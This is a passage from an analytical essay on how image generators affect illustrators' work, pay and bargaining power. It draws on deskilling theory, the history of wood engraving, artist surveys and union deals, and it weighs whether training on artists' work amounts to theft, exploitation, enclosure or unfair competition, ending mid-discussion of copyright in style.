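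Taylor had to turn the machinists' craft into explicit rules, whereas a developer needs only finished pictures to train an image generator, and nobody at the studio ends up knowing how the illustrator works. Taylor's system also relied on management keeping the knowledge to itself, but anyone, including the illustrator, can use a generator for a few pounds. Braverman's theory is therefore better at explaining why a studio would want cheaper drawing than at explaining who will control the tools.

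Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* argues that Babbage's ideas about dividing labour led directly to his calculating machines, and so connect the early factory to AI. It also concedes that the 1950s fears of mass unemployment from automation were mostly exaggerated at the time.

People who sell or write about generators often talk as if ideas and drawing were separable. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) analysed 188 online articles and 19 descriptions of AI products for creative work. It found that they presented the concept as more valuable than its execution, and quickly acquired skills as more valuable than ones that take years to learn. One article called generators "creative factories". This is evidence of how companies promote the tools, which may have little to do with how artists use them.

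### Why culture looked like an exception

In *Making Capital from Culture* (1992), the sociologist Bill Ryan argued that companies can never fully standardise art. They can't treat artists as interchangeable, because part of what they sell is that a particular person made the work. A publisher can sell the same novel with a different typesetter, but not with a different novelist. Ryan thought companies still kept some control. They gave their best-known artists more freedom, but had salaried creative staff work within formats such as genres and series.

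In *The Cultural Industries*, David Hesmondhalgh describes the usual compromise as loose control of "symbol creators" (the people who make up songs, stories and pictures) and tight control of distribution and marketing. Because nobody can reliably predict a hit, companies leave the creators fairly free, put out many works and expect the successes to pay for the failures. An illustrator may be able to design a book cover fairly freely but have no say in whether shops put the book in the window.

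Cultural work was never completely exempt from the division of labour. In the 1930s, the Disney studio had its leading animators draw the main poses. Assistants drew the movements in between, and a separate department, made up mostly of women on much lower pay, traced and painted the results. This fits Babbage's principle that dividing a job by skill lets an employer pay higher wages only for the parts that need more skill. It worked because audiences were paying to see Snow White and did not care who had drawn each frame.

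Style imitation removes part of the obstacle that Ryan described, making an artist easier to replace when the client wants only the look of her work, but not when the client also wants her name. Artists who work in a house style already had the least protection, because their employer had organised the work so that one artist could take over from another.

Generators could also tighten managers' control over creative work. Companies left artists alone partly because detailed orders annoyed them and produced bad work. With a generator, a manager can request forty versions of a picture and then ask for a bigger hat in each. But the manager still has to judge which version is good, and cheaper pictures don't make it easier to predict what the public will like.

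### What happened to the wood engravers

Critics of Braverman reply that workers resist, that new skills replace old ones, and that taste and judgement become more valuable when execution gets cheap. All three happened to some extent when photography took over the reproduction of magazine illustrations.

For most of the nineteenth century, a magazine could print a drawing alongside type only if an engraver first cut it into a block of wood. The illustrator drew on the block, and the engraver cut away everything between the lines. For urgent news pictures, workshops bolted small blocks together for the drawing, then took them apart and gave each piece to a different engraver, so that a large picture could be ready overnight. Designing the picture and cutting it were already separate jobs, but the engraver still had a lot to decide. If the illustrator had used a grey wash, for example, the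 engraver had to work out which pattern of lines would look grey in print. Illustrators did not always like the results. Dante Gabriel Rossetti wrote a comic verse begging the Dalziel brothers, who ran a leading London workshop, to spare his block.

The halftone process, which spread in the 1880s and 1890s, photographed a picture through a fine screen that broke it into dots. A chemical process then etched the dots into a metal plate. According to the historian Frank Luther Mott, the American magazine *The Century* had paid up to $300 for a full-page wood engraving, while a halftone cost less than $20. Within about twenty years, magazines had largely stopped using wood engravers, and the Dalziels' firm failed in 1893.

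Engravers were in a poor position to resist, because a magazine that bought halftones did not need an engraver. Taylor's machinists had fought him for nearly three years by holding down their output, and even the labourers he trained to replace them joined in. They could do this because somebody still had to run the lathes. Some American engravers had meanwhile become extremely good at imitating brushstrokes and the texture of paint, but the camera was about to do something similar for a fraction of the price.

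Halftone plates did create a need for new skills in photography, etching and finishing, and some wood engravers found work touching up the plates by hand. American photoengravers formed their own union and became well-paid craftsmen. But a wood engraver who had spent years learning to cut boxwood could not count on getting one of those jobs.

Taylor had made the same argument for his own system, saying that it let labourers do work that had once needed a machinist, while machinists could become foremen. Braverman replied that this looks convincing while an industry is growing, because newcomers never knew the old craft and some of the experienced workers get promoted. He thought that over several generations people come to expect less of a skilled job. His reply is hard to test because he can discount any new skill as less than the one it replaced, though the photoengravers' skills seem real.

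Judgement also became more valuable, mostly to the benefit of illustrators. The camera reproduced their lines without an engraver's interpretation, and cheap printing helped magazines multiply. In the early 1900s, *Collier's* magazine agreed to pay Charles Dana Gibson $100,000 for a hundred drawings. Wood engraving survived as an art, practised by people who designed and cut their own blocks.

So the critics were right about the trade as a whole, but most of the gains went to people other than the engravers. Illustrators today could be like the engravers when a client wants more pictures with a familiar look, and closer to Gibson when a client wants an original idea. But the halftone process needed a new drawing from Gibson for every new picture, an advantage that today's illustrators lack.

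For taste to raise an illustrator's pay, buyers must also be able to recognise it. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked people to explain why they preferred certain passages, general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while trained writers talked about narrative voice, imagery and syntax. If clients judge pictures the way general readers judge prose, many of an illustrator's finest decisions will earn her nothing extra.

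### Refusal and pressure

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* provides the most detailed recent evidence on how artists are responding. The researchers surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026 and checked portfolios or other evidence for everyone they recruited online. About three-quarters of the artists earned most of their income from art.

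| Artists' answers | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Dislike generative AI | 99% |
| Never use it in their work | 85% |
| Come across AI images in their work every day | 45% |
| Clients or bosses expect faster work | 33% |
| Have lost bargaining power as individuals | 57% |
| Have gained bargaining power as individuals | 6% |

Artists refuse to use AI in different ways. One artist had stopped updating Photoshop and kept having to turn off new features. Another had experimented with Midjourney but gave it up on learning that its developers had used artists' work without permission. Some use a chatbot to transcribe meetings or find marketing keywords but won't use one for any work on pictures. Others refuse to generate images but still have to start from pictures that their clients have generated.

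About a third of the artists said their bosses or clients encouraged AI, a third said their bosses or clients discouraged it, and a third said neither. Those whose bosses encouraged it tended to be in formal employment. One said the encouragement was so strong "it feels mandatory", and another's boss told employees to embrace AI if they wanted a future in the company. Those who were discouraged from using it were mostly freelancers or dealt directly with clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their reputations. A scientific illustrator said art directors would blacklist anyone they caught using it.

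We would expect this pattern from Braverman's first premise. An employer who pays for an artist's time gains if she works faster, and so cares about her method. A client who pays a fixed fee doesn't benefit directly when she saves three hours, unless the client can then push down the fee.

The figures on refusal are much less reliable. The researchers used one illustrator's contacts, a convention and social media to recruit for a survey about AI's effects on work, and they warn that people with strong negative views may have been more likely to reply. By contrast, most creative workers in the survey by Envato, which sells AI tools, used AI every day. Neither group is typical. The 378 artists show that many professionals can still earn a living without generators, but not how many people have tried and failed.

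### From drawing to correcting

*Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) looks at the quality of jobs as well as their number. It reports on CREAATIF, a British research project that surveyed 283 creative workers in 2024 and held workshops with 52 more. Only 31 of the survey respondents worked in visual arts and design. Three-quarters of all respondents were union members, because unions did much of the distribution.

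Their results for employees and freelancers seem at first to contradict the pattern above:

| Effect of generative AI | Employees | Freelancers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity has improved | 46% | 27% |
| Job security has improved | 16% | 5% |
| Pay has got worse | 30% | 61% |
| Terms and conditions have got worse | 27% | 47% |

Employees may be under more pressure to use AI, but freelancers are more likely to say that it has cost them money. An employee still receives a salary while her job changes, at least for a time, whereas a freelancer's client can stop hiring her.

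One respondent, a translator, was "no longer commissioned to produce work, but to review AI-generated content". Another translator had repeatedly received requests to edit machine translations of literary texts for far less than the normal rate. The machine translations were unintelligible and took more work to fix than translating from scratch would have.

The second translator's experience is not quite deskilling. In Babbage's example, an employer pays less for an hour of work because the work needs less skill. Making sense of a garbled literary translation needs at least as much skill as translating the original, yet the client paid less. Calling the job "editing" may have helped lower the price, but the translator's weak bargaining position seems to explain the lower pay better than any change in the skill required.

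Katell and colleagues retell a similar case from the Chinese games industry. A freelance illustrator used to spend a week on a promotional poster, from the first sketch to the final colour. Later she got offers to fix the lighting and crooked body parts in generated images, for a tenth of her original rate. If a repair takes half a day, her hourly pay is unchanged, but she needs ten such jobs to fill a week. If it takes two days, her hourly pay has fallen by three-quarters. In either case, she no longer makes the sketch, where she used to make most of the decisions.

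Some employers hired artists to draw and now expect them to prompt AI. One designer and illustrator in the 378-artist survey recalled frequent pressure to use AI at a large corporation, which promoted it as more efficient. A CREAATIF workshop participant said an art director's job was turning into overseeing AI instead of making pictures from scratch. These accounts show that employers have begun to change jobs this way, but nobody has counted how often it happens.

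Kristofer Erickson conducted case studies of six commercial AI products. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, he found that the firms had redefined human roles and skills rather than replacing people, and had made the human contribution less visible. In 2022, for example, *Cosmopolitan* announced that its first AI-generated cover "only took 20 seconds to make". Karen X. Cheng, the artist who made it with DALL-E, pointed out that each attempt took 20 seconds and that she had needed hundreds.

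This hidden work counts against the claim that using generators takes no skill. But it can also lower the artist's pay, since a client who believes that a cover takes 20 seconds will not expect to pay for two days' work. Erickson's cases are products that firms chose to promote as AI work, and a company that quietly generates a picture of a beer glass probably puts far less labour into it.

About half of the respondents to the CREAATIF survey said that AI had made their work less meaningful, but 26% of those aged 30 or under said that it had made their work more meaningful. Among men, 19% said that AI had given them more choice over how, when and where they worked, and 16% said that it had given them less. Among women, the figures were 8% and 32%. The researchers don't establish why men and women answered differently. One possible reason is that they do different kinds of creative work.

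### Who gets to learn

Image generators could damage the illustration trade by removing the jobs in which beginners learn, even if they did only the easy work and left skilled illustrators' work unchanged. Training could suffer in this way without any established artist becoming less skilled.

In the studio example, four assistants earned £15 an hour for the easier work. They also saw which of their drawings the illustrator redrew, and why. The studio saves their wages by using a generator, but in ten years somebody will still have to do the two skilled hours. No studio has much reason to pay to train assistants, because they may leave to work for a competitor, and each studio would rather hire artists that others have trained.

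The nearest thing to direct evidence is mixed. In the CREAATIF survey, 26% said that AI had improved their opportunities to learn and progress, and 25% said that it had reduced them. Respondents aged 31 to 40 were the most negative, with 39% reporting reduced opportunities. Only 33 respondents were 30 or younger, and the survey probably missed people who had failed to get a first job. Katell and colleagues also cite a study of game development interns, many of whom were encouraged to use AI tools but were reluctant for ethical and practical reasons.

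Illustrators may suffer less from this than animators or concept artists, because many of them never had an assistant's job. They practised at home without pay and learned from small commissions. The danger for them is losing those commissions. A £100 drawing for a local café gives a beginner a deadline, a client who changes her mind and something to put in a portfolio. If the café generates the picture with AI instead, the beginner has to get her first experience on a job where mistakes have worse consequences.

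To test the claim, researchers would need to follow art school graduates for several years and compare their first jobs and later skill with those of people who graduated before 2022. A fall in junior hiring would not be enough evidence on its own, since beginners might learn just as well by correcting generated pictures. That seems doubtful for drawing, because it is hard to see what is wrong with a hand if you have never learned to draw one.

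### Why screenwriters can bargain and illustrators often can't

The strongest limits on how employers use AI have come from unions in film and television. The Writers Guild of America struck for five months in 2023 and won an agreement that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes them disclose if any material they give a writer is AI-generated. Such material doesn't count as literary or source material. A studio therefore can't generate a rough script and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite, whereas illustrators who redraw AI images have no such protection.

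In 2023, actors won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of themselves, and video game performers won similar rules in 2025 after a strike that lasted almost a year. The Animation Guild, which represents many artists at the big American studios, won weaker protections. Under the agreement its members approved in December 2024, studios have to tell artists when a job involves generative AI and discuss it with them if asked, but can still make them use it. Some of the guild's negotiators publicly opposed the deal for this reason, but about three-quarters of those voting accepted it.

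In Braverman's terms, the writers kept control over how they work, while the animators mainly won the right to be told about changes. None of these agreements sets a general limit on how many jobs a studio may cut.

Most freelance illustrators have no equivalent. In the survey of 378 artists, 38% worked in an industry with organised labour, but only 12% belonged to a union. American labour law protects collective bargaining by employees but not by independent contractors. Competition law in the United States and Britain generally treats each freelancer as a separate business, so if a magazine offers ten illustrators £350 for a cover and they agree to refuse anything below £450, they may be fixing prices.

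Copyright partly explains the difference. American screenwriters usually work for hire, so the studio owns the script and the writers count as employees who can bargain collectively. Illustrators usually keep their copyright and license it as a business would, so each has to negotiate alone, even though they have more to sell than screenwriters do.

The rules have some exceptions. In 2022 an American appeals court ruled that jockeys in Puerto Rico could refuse to race in a dispute over pay, even if they were independent contractors, because they were selling only their labour. An illustrator who licenses pictures might not qualify. That year the European Commission said it would not act against freelancers without employees who bargain together with a client that has at least ten staff or a turnover above €2 million. This would cover most large publishers but not a small magazine.

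Without collective agreements, each artist has to object alone. A voice actor told the CREAATIF researchers about asking a small company for a clause on AI. The company promised not to sell or clone the actor's voice but refused to put that promise in the contract, and eventually stopped replying. Another participant disliked signing contracts that allowed AI training but could not afford to keep turning down the income.

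Even if the law let illustrators bargain collectively, they would have less power than television writers had in 2023. Studios could not easily make a series without writers, but a magazine that needs a picture quickly can generate one. Illustrators who jointly refused low fees would probably do best with clients who want human work, such as the book publishers that already forbid their artists to use AI.

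## Is training on artists' work a form of appropriation?

When an illustrator loses a book cover to a generator, her own pictures may have helped to train it. Developers collected billions of pictures from the web, mostly without asking or paying the people who made them. Many artists call this theft, while others who share their anger call it exploitation, enclosure or unfair competition. These are different charges with different premises:

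| Charge | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft | Artists own their pictures. Developers used them for training without permission, and this use needed permission. | Developers stole from artists. |
| Exploitation | Part of a generator's value comes from artists' work. Developers keep that value and pay the artists nothing. | Developers exploit artists as unpaid workers. |
| Enclosure | Styles, genres and conventions belong to everyone. Developers turn them into a product that they own. | Developers are making shared culture into private capital. |
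| Unfair competition | Developers need artists' past work to build a generator. They then use it to undercut the same artists' future work. | Developers compete unfairly with artists. |

Appropriation means taking the product or value of someone's work without consent or adequate return. Any of these claims, if true, would make training a kind of appropriation, but an objection to one may not affect the others.

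### Was anything stolen?

On the American television programme *60 Minutes*, the artist Molly Crabapple called generative AI "the greatest art heist in history". In *CHANGING THE CONVERSATION ON ART + AI*, Bonner (2026) takes the accusation seriously but starts from the legal meaning of theft, which depends on taking something, whereas training leaves every picture where it was.

In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024) agrees that nobody has lost a picture but argues that training on artists' work is a theft of their labour. The charge of plagiarism doesn't quite fit, because generators only occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly. Users do copy the styles of named artists, such as the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, but so do students who are learning to draw.

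The argument comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. He held that people own themselves and therefore their labour, and that if they mix their labour with something nobody owns, they come to own the result. On this view, an artist who turns unowned ideas, shapes and techniques into a picture owns the picture. Goetze quotes an artist who compares developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers.

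One objection is that a farmer whose wheat is stolen has less wheat, while an artist whose picture is used for training still has the picture. Goetze replies that theft is wrong because the thief uses something that belongs to someone else without their consent. If somebody borrowed your bicycle every night while you were asleep and always brought it back clean, you would have lost nothing, but you would still have good reason to object.

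This seems right, but it can't apply to every use. A critic can count the adjectives in a novel without asking the novelist. A trained model mostly contains facts of a similar kind, such as how often cypress trees appear in Van Gogh's pictures. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours his tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes his juice. Goetze sets Nozick's criticisms of Locke aside, but they matter here because the dispute is about how far an artist's labour gives her a claim on what others learn from her picture.

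### Learning from other artists

JooHee Yoon learned from Roger Duvoisin's book and owed him nothing for it. If she could do that, why shouldn't a developer train a model on her pictures? Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, argues that anyone who can legally see something should be free to analyse it and build on it. (The essay appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.)

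One answer is that artists share their work on the understanding that other artists will study it, and they are usually glad when that happens. But until recently most didn't know that developers were collecting it to train generators, so they can't have accepted this use. Goetze compares these artists to people who share personal details on Facebook to keep in touch with friends, not to help the company target advertisements.

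What creators have done since then supports this. The marketplace Tess offered to pay illustrators to let it train a generator on their work, and few agreed. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent books carry a statement forbidding AI training, although such statements probably have no legal force. The argument also applies to new work. Anyone who posts a picture in 2026 knows that a developer may collect it, but posting it isn't consent, just as leaving a bicycle outside a shop isn't consent to its theft.

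The philosopher James McIntyre suggests that people differ from models in having a right to freedom of thought, which outweighs a creator's claim to control who learns from her work. He relies more on a comparison with art galleries, which can let visitors look but forbid photography. A website can similarly admit people but block the programs that collect training data. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, objects that this protects the website's owner, and most artists depend on websites they don't own. Meta, for example, trains its models on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007.

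Bozenhard proposes that we can ask an artist to justify what she borrows, and praise or blame her for it, but can't do this with a model. However, people collect the training data, and those who train models can answer for what they borrow, just as artists can. Ogbogu Kalu, for example, accepted that Hollie Mengert had reason to object to a model he had trained on her work, and took her name off it.

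The difference in scale is easier to defend. LAION-5B, a widely used training set, contains nearly five billion captioned pictures. Someone who looked at a new picture every second, without sleeping, would need about 158 years to see that many. A human imitator also has to draw each new picture, whereas a generator can supply millions of users. Goetze argues that this deprives artists of opportunities to earn a living, and that royalties would not remedy the injustice. But if the injustice would remain after developers had paid for the pictures, it sounds more like unfair competition than theft.

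### Are artists working for the developer?

In Marx's account of exploitation, a worker sells her time to an employer, who keeps the value she produces beyond her wages. Goetze points out that this doesn't fit illustrators, who own their tools and sell no labour to AI developers. Some later writers in the Marxist tradition reply that people can be "unwitting labourers", who work for a company without knowing it.

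A clear example is reCAPTCHA, a test that asks website visitors to prove they are human. Early versions showed two distorted words. One had a known answer and served as the test. A computer had failed to read the other in a scanned page, so visitors were transcribing it. Google bought the system in 2009 and used it to help digitise books. The visitors did not know they were working, had not agreed to it and were not paid. They only wanted to get into the website, much as an illustrator who posts a portfolio only wants to attract clients.

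But the visitor read the word because the system had set it as a task. The illustrator may have drawn her picture years earlier for a magazine that paid her, and she would have drawn it the same way if generators had never existed. If that counts as working for the developer, then Duvoisin was also working for Yoon. Critics would have a more convincing charge if they dropped the claim that she is a worker and argued only that the developer profits from her work without giving her a share.

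Her share might be tiny, because one picture among billions makes almost no difference. But artists as a group may still be owed a lot. Suppose every tenfold increase in the number of training pictures, *N*, adds one point to a generator's quality, *Q*:

*Q* = log₁₀ *N*

With five billion pictures, *Q* is about 9.7. Removing any one picture lowers it by less than a ten-billionth of a point. Across all five billion pictures, these losses add up to only 0.43 points, about 4.5% of the total, even though there would be no generator without any pictures. If developers paid for each picture according to the difference it made on its own, they would keep more than 95% of the value, because any one picture is dispensable once they have the rest. Real generators won't follow this formula exactly, but something similar happens whenever extra pictures help less and less. This gives artists a reason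 to bargain as a group.

The objection fails when a model is fine-tuned on one artist's portfolio. Kalu's generator differed from the ordinary version of Stable Diffusion because it was fine-tuned on 32 of Mengert's illustrations.

### Can anyone enclose a style?

"Primitive accumulation" was Marx's term for the process that separated people from the land and tools they lived by, which gave early capitalists both property and workers. His best-known example was the enclosure of English common land, where villagers had grazed animals and gathered fuel. According to Potter's *The Cognitive Commons*, Acts of Parliament had turned about six million acres of it into private property by the mid-nineteenth century. Many of the people who had used the commons became wage labourers or paupers, or emigrated.

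Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, argues that AI makes a similar enclosure of shared knowledge possible. For illustrators, the commons would include everything that copyright leaves free, such as styles, genres and the big eyes of Japanese comics. A company trains a generator on pictures full of these conventions and charges people to use it. Some illustrators then end up in something like the villagers' position. The closest parallel is probably the Chinese games illustrator who used to paint posters and then got offers to repair generated ones.

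Enclosing a field stopped villagers from grazing cows on it, but training AI on drawings with big eyes doesn't stop anyone else from drawing them. Williams accepts that AI doesn't work quite like a fence, and adds that floods of generated "slop" undermine the social systems that support a commons. Digital artists on DeviantArt also seem to have published less after the site added a generator, and *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) mentions fan fiction writers who have taken down public work. When people withhold work, a commons can shrink without anyone owning it, which is more like overgrazing than enclosure.

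Competition also limits what developers can charge, since rival companies and free models offer the same conventions. The accusation of enclosure would be much stronger if only two or three companies could afford to train a generator, and some critics think stronger ownership rights for artists would lead to that.

### Who would benefit from stronger ownership?

The American digital-rights group EFF warns that companies controlling large amounts of training data could use that control to weaken competition. The blog Copyhype replies that AI companies already pay engineers, chip makers and electricity suppliers, and nobody says those payments threaten competition. This is a good argument against expecting artists to supply their work for free, but it doesn't show that licence fees would reach artists, because publishers, record labels and picture libraries hold or manage many of the rights.

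Parker and Goldenfein's *Labor not property* (2025) shows how hard it would be to divide fees for AI training among musicians. If fees followed the number of streams, the ten most popular artists would get about 36%. If they followed the number of recordings, Joy Division, who made very few, could get less than the bands that imitated them. Parker and Goldenfein also object in principle to paying a rock star because a model learned rock from her records, since this treats her as part-owner of a style that generations of musicians developed together. Copyright left such styles free, and white musicians used that freedom to profit from gospel and blues. Parker and Goldenfein think AI companies are now exploiting the same freedom, but they don't want to stop this by making genres private property.

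In *Style and Revenge*, Malevé (2024) questions whether even an individual style belongs to one person. He discusses the lawsuit that the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and other companies. When a user asks for a picture in Ortiz's style, the generator relies on what it learned from her pictures and from many similar ones by other people. He argues that her name also depends on those other people, because a style becomes recognisable through repetition.

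Malevé borrows the term artistic "dark matter" from the artist and activist Gregory Sholette, who uses it for the many assistants, teachers, amateurs and unsuccessful artists whose work supports and resembles that of the few who get the credit. He calls style imitation "the revenge of those who are deemed redundant". Anyone who makes pictures could in theory join the lawsuit, but it presents full-time professionals as the typical members. If the plaintiffs win, he fears, recognised artists may get a share of the revenue while amateurs lose a useful tool. If they lose, companies will conclude that everything online is free to take. He rejects both the idea that a picture belongs only to its author and the idea that it is just data, because both ignore what artists owe one another.

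Malevé explains well why other people's pictures matter to a style, and his worry about who would benefit is reasonable. But most illustrators earn far too little to be called a privileged class, and generators seem to have replaced cheap, generic work more than commissions for well-known artists. An unknown artist may enjoy using a generator and still lose the small jobs that paid her bills. His argument also applies less well to fine-tuning, where other people's pictures may supply subjects such as elephants, but one artist supplies most of the recognisable style.

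### What is unfair about the competition?

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes creators who may have to compete on cost and speed with models trained on a lifetime of their own work. American law has sometimes recognised a similar complaint. In 1918 the Supreme Court ruled against a news agency that had copied a rival's reports, accusing it of trying to "reap where it has not sown". Geddes (2026), in *The New Art Forgers*, discusses the newer legal idea that training may infringe copyright if generated works dilute the market for similar ones.

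New technology has often ruined skilled workers without being widely considered unfair. Power looms ruined handloom weavers, and halftone printing ruined wood engravers. Customers gained each time, as they do from cheap pictures, and it isn't obvious that illustrators deserve more protection than weavers did. Illustrators' best reply is that their pictures helped to build the generators that are replacing them, whereas halftone printing did not depend on the engravers' blocks.

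This difference is real, but it doesn't explain all of their loss. Suppose two developers build generators that are equally good at making magazine covers. The first trained its generator partly on an illustrator's pictures, and the second used only pictures by people who died before 1900. If a magazine uses either generator instead of hiring her, she loses £1,000. The first developer may owe her something for using her work, but we can't work out how much from her loss, since she would have lost the same amount to the generator that didn't use it. For the loss itself, she has the same kind of claim as the weavers had, on everyone who gains from the new technology.

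### Five hard cases

The charges come apart when some of the usual facts are missing:

| Case | Theft | Exploitation | Enclosure | Unfair competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An artist who died long ago | No | No | Yes, if a company owns the model | Not towards the dead artist |
| A company's model trained only on licensed stock | No, if the licence covers training | Only if the pay is poor | Yes | No, though artists still lose work |
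| A non-profit open model trained without permission | Yes | Weak | No | Yes |
| A human who imitates by hand | No | No | No | Yes, on a small scale |
| An artist who consents to a company's training and still loses work | No | Only if the pay is poor or she had little choice | Yes | No, though she still loses work |

Training on the work of an artist who died recently differs from training on that of Alphonse Mucha, who died so long ago that his pictures are in the public domain in most countries. The South Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi, famous for drawing huge scenes from memory, died in October 2022, and within days somebody had released an image generator trained on his work. Many artists were furious, even though he could no longer lose commissions, which suggests that they care about consent as well as money. His heirs could also allege theft on his behalf.

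Whether training on licensed stock is appropriation depends largely on what the contributors knew they were agreeing to. Someone who accepted a library's general terms in 2015 did not necessarily agree to AI training. Intermediaries may also agree on artists' behalf. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs, for example, made deals with two licensing companies before launching a music generator in 2025. If the contributors did agree, Goetze seems to have little left to object to, having said that one older kind of generator would avoid these faults if its developers trained it on public-domain pictures or with permission. This concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that royalties would not cure the injustice. An illustrator who never sold stock pictures can still lose commissions to a model trained only on licensed stock, but the model's developer took nothing from her.

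Giving a model away doesn't make up for training it without permission. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts LAION-5B with Common Voice, a collection of speech that volunteers record and give to the public domain. Both are open, but only Common Voice's contributors chose to take part. A non-profit developer doesn't profit from artists' work, which weakens the charge of exploitation, but companies can still profit from using the model. A free generator may be the best kind for the cultural commons, but it may also be the worst for illustrators' incomes, because it puts more pressure on their fees than an expensive one does.

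A studio designer might imitate a freelancer's style by hand, working from her portfolio, so that a client needn't hire her. Goetze would call a very close imitation plagiarism, because the designer takes credit for a style that someone else developed, but plagiarism is different from labour theft. The designer also uses the freelancer's past work to undercut her, as the developer of a generator does. Anyone who objects to generators for this reason should object to the studio too, even though it can take only a few jobs at a time.

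An artist who consents to training may have made a sensible choice and still end up worse off. Suppose a developer offers £200 each to 1,000 illustrators and needs 500 to accept to build a good generator. If it succeeds, each of the 1,000 will lose £1,000 of work, including those who refused. An illustrator who expects at least 500 others to accept can't expect to prevent the loss by refusing, so she does better to take the £200. If everyone reasons like this, each is £800 worse off than if they had all refused. Asking each artist separately respects her ownership but doesn't protect artists as a group.

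### Consent, wages, public ownership or a levy

Many artists demand "consent, credit and compensation". *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined it in 2017 to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. When applied to training, consent means that artists understand how their work will be used and freely permit it. Credit means acknowledging their contribution to the model, and compensation means giving them money or some other benefit. After interviewing 20 artists, writers and programmers, Kyi and colleagues concluded that these principles are more complicated than the slogan suggests.

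If training on artists' work is theft, the natural remedy is to require developers to ask first and leave out the work of anyone who refuses. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues against treating permission as all or nothing. Conditional permission would have suited the artist who worried that Tess might help a cigarette brand use her style.

Crediting artists doesn't directly address any of the four charges, but creative workers will sometimes give up money for credit, according to research that Kyi and colleagues cite. A magazine can print an illustrator's name beside her picture, but a generated picture may draw on the work of millions of people. *Dream machine* (2026) describes a startup, Musical AI, that aims to calculate how much each training input contributed to an output. If this works, it could help with payment as well as credit.

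If training exploits artists, the remedy is wages or a share of the profits. Parker and Goldenfein want artists to organise as workers and AI companies to help pay for a basic artists' wage. Such a wage would avoid the need to price one picture among billions, but somebody would have to decide who counts as an artist. Malevé is rightly wary of that decision, because a rule that favours full-time professionals would exclude many of the other people whose pictures trained the model.

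If the problem is enclosure, paying individual owners doesn't solve it. Bot Populi suggests public AI infrastructure instead, and Parker and Goldenfein want generators to become public utilities, like water or libraries. People would then own what developers had built from their shared culture. But an illustrator could lose a magazine cover commission to a public generator as easily as to a private one. The government could pay her separately, as Britain pays authors when public libraries lend their books.

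A levy is the best remedy for artists' loss of work, because developers would owe it even if they had licensed every picture. One artist quoted in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) proposed a narrower tax on using AI art from models trained on an artist's own work. Germany has charged a levy on recording equipment since the 1960s to compensate for private copying.

Suppose a 5% levy on £1 billion in revenue from image generators raises £50 million. Dividing it equally among five billion pictures in the training data would pay a penny per picture, or £5 to an illustrator with 500 of them. Dividing it equally among 20,000 artists who have lost work would pay each of them £2,500, whether or not a developer ever used their pictures.

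## Can artists stop others from using their styles?

A levy would pay illustrators for lost work, but it wouldn't let them refuse the use of their work or style. Many would rather be able to refuse, and at present they mostly can't. An illustrator can stop people from copying her pictures, and American courts may yet decide that she can stop developers from training on them. But nobody needs her permission to make a new picture in her style.

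### Where copyright stops

Copyright protects expression, the particular way someone carries out an idea, but not the idea itself. For example, Yi (2026) writes in *When Style Becomes Substance* that anyone may paint a tree with leaves, but the size, colour and shape of the tree in one painting are that painter's expression. American courts have usually treated style as an idea.

British law draws much the same line. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz defended it in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), warning that copyright in style would almost amount to a monopoly over artists' techniques and conventions.

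It can be hard to tell whether someone has copied a style or a picture when the result resembles one particular picture. In 1976 the New Yorker ran a cover by Saul Steinberg that showed a few blocks of Manhattan in detail, then the Hudson River, then the rest of the world squeezed into a strip. Eight years later, Columbia Pictures advertised *Moscow on the Hudson*, a comedy about a Soviet musician who defects in New York, with a poster showing the view across Manhattan in the opposite direction, towards Moscow. The studio's art director had bought a copy of Steinberg's picture and told the illustrator to use it.

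In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a federal judge ruled that Columbia's poster infringed Steinberg's copyright. He agreed that anyone could use the idea of a map showing a self-centred New Yorker's view of the world. But the poster also had Steinberg's spiky lettering, his bands of colour at the horizon and several of his buildings, with much of their detail. He added that the stylistic resemblance mattered because style is "one ingredient of 'expression'".

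The judge did not give Steinberg a right to his style. If Columbia's illustrator had used the same spiky line for a portrait of the film's star, Robin Williams, the judge would have had much weaker grounds for finding infringement.

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues in *Elements of Style* (2024) that courts rely on style more than the usual rule suggests. A style can be a combination of choices about line, colour, lettering and composition, and that combination is protectable in a particular picture even though anyone may be free to use each choice separately. An English judge reasoned similarly in a 2012 case about a tea company whose packaging showed a red London bus against a grey Westminster. A souvenir company already sold such a picture. The tea company had used different photographs, but the judge found that it had copied a substantial part of the composition and the contrast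 between the bus and its surroundings.

American courts don't protect every combination of features. In 2003 an appeals court ruled that the glass artist Richard Satava couldn't stop a rival from making lifelike jellyfish inside clear glass, because the features their sculptures shared came mostly from jellyfish and from the usual ways of working glass.

Sobel's account helps an illustrator most when a copy repeats much of one of her pictures, and least when someone applies her style to a subject she has never drawn. If she has never drawn elephants, for example, she has no picture of her own to compare with a generated one. A court can compare the features of two pictures, but it has no similar way to compare the habitual choices behind them.

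### Training, outputs and the market

An artist who sues over a generator can raise three questions, and style matters to a different degree in each:

| Question | What the court examines | How far style counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the training need permission? | The copies that the developer made of her pictures | Very little by itself |
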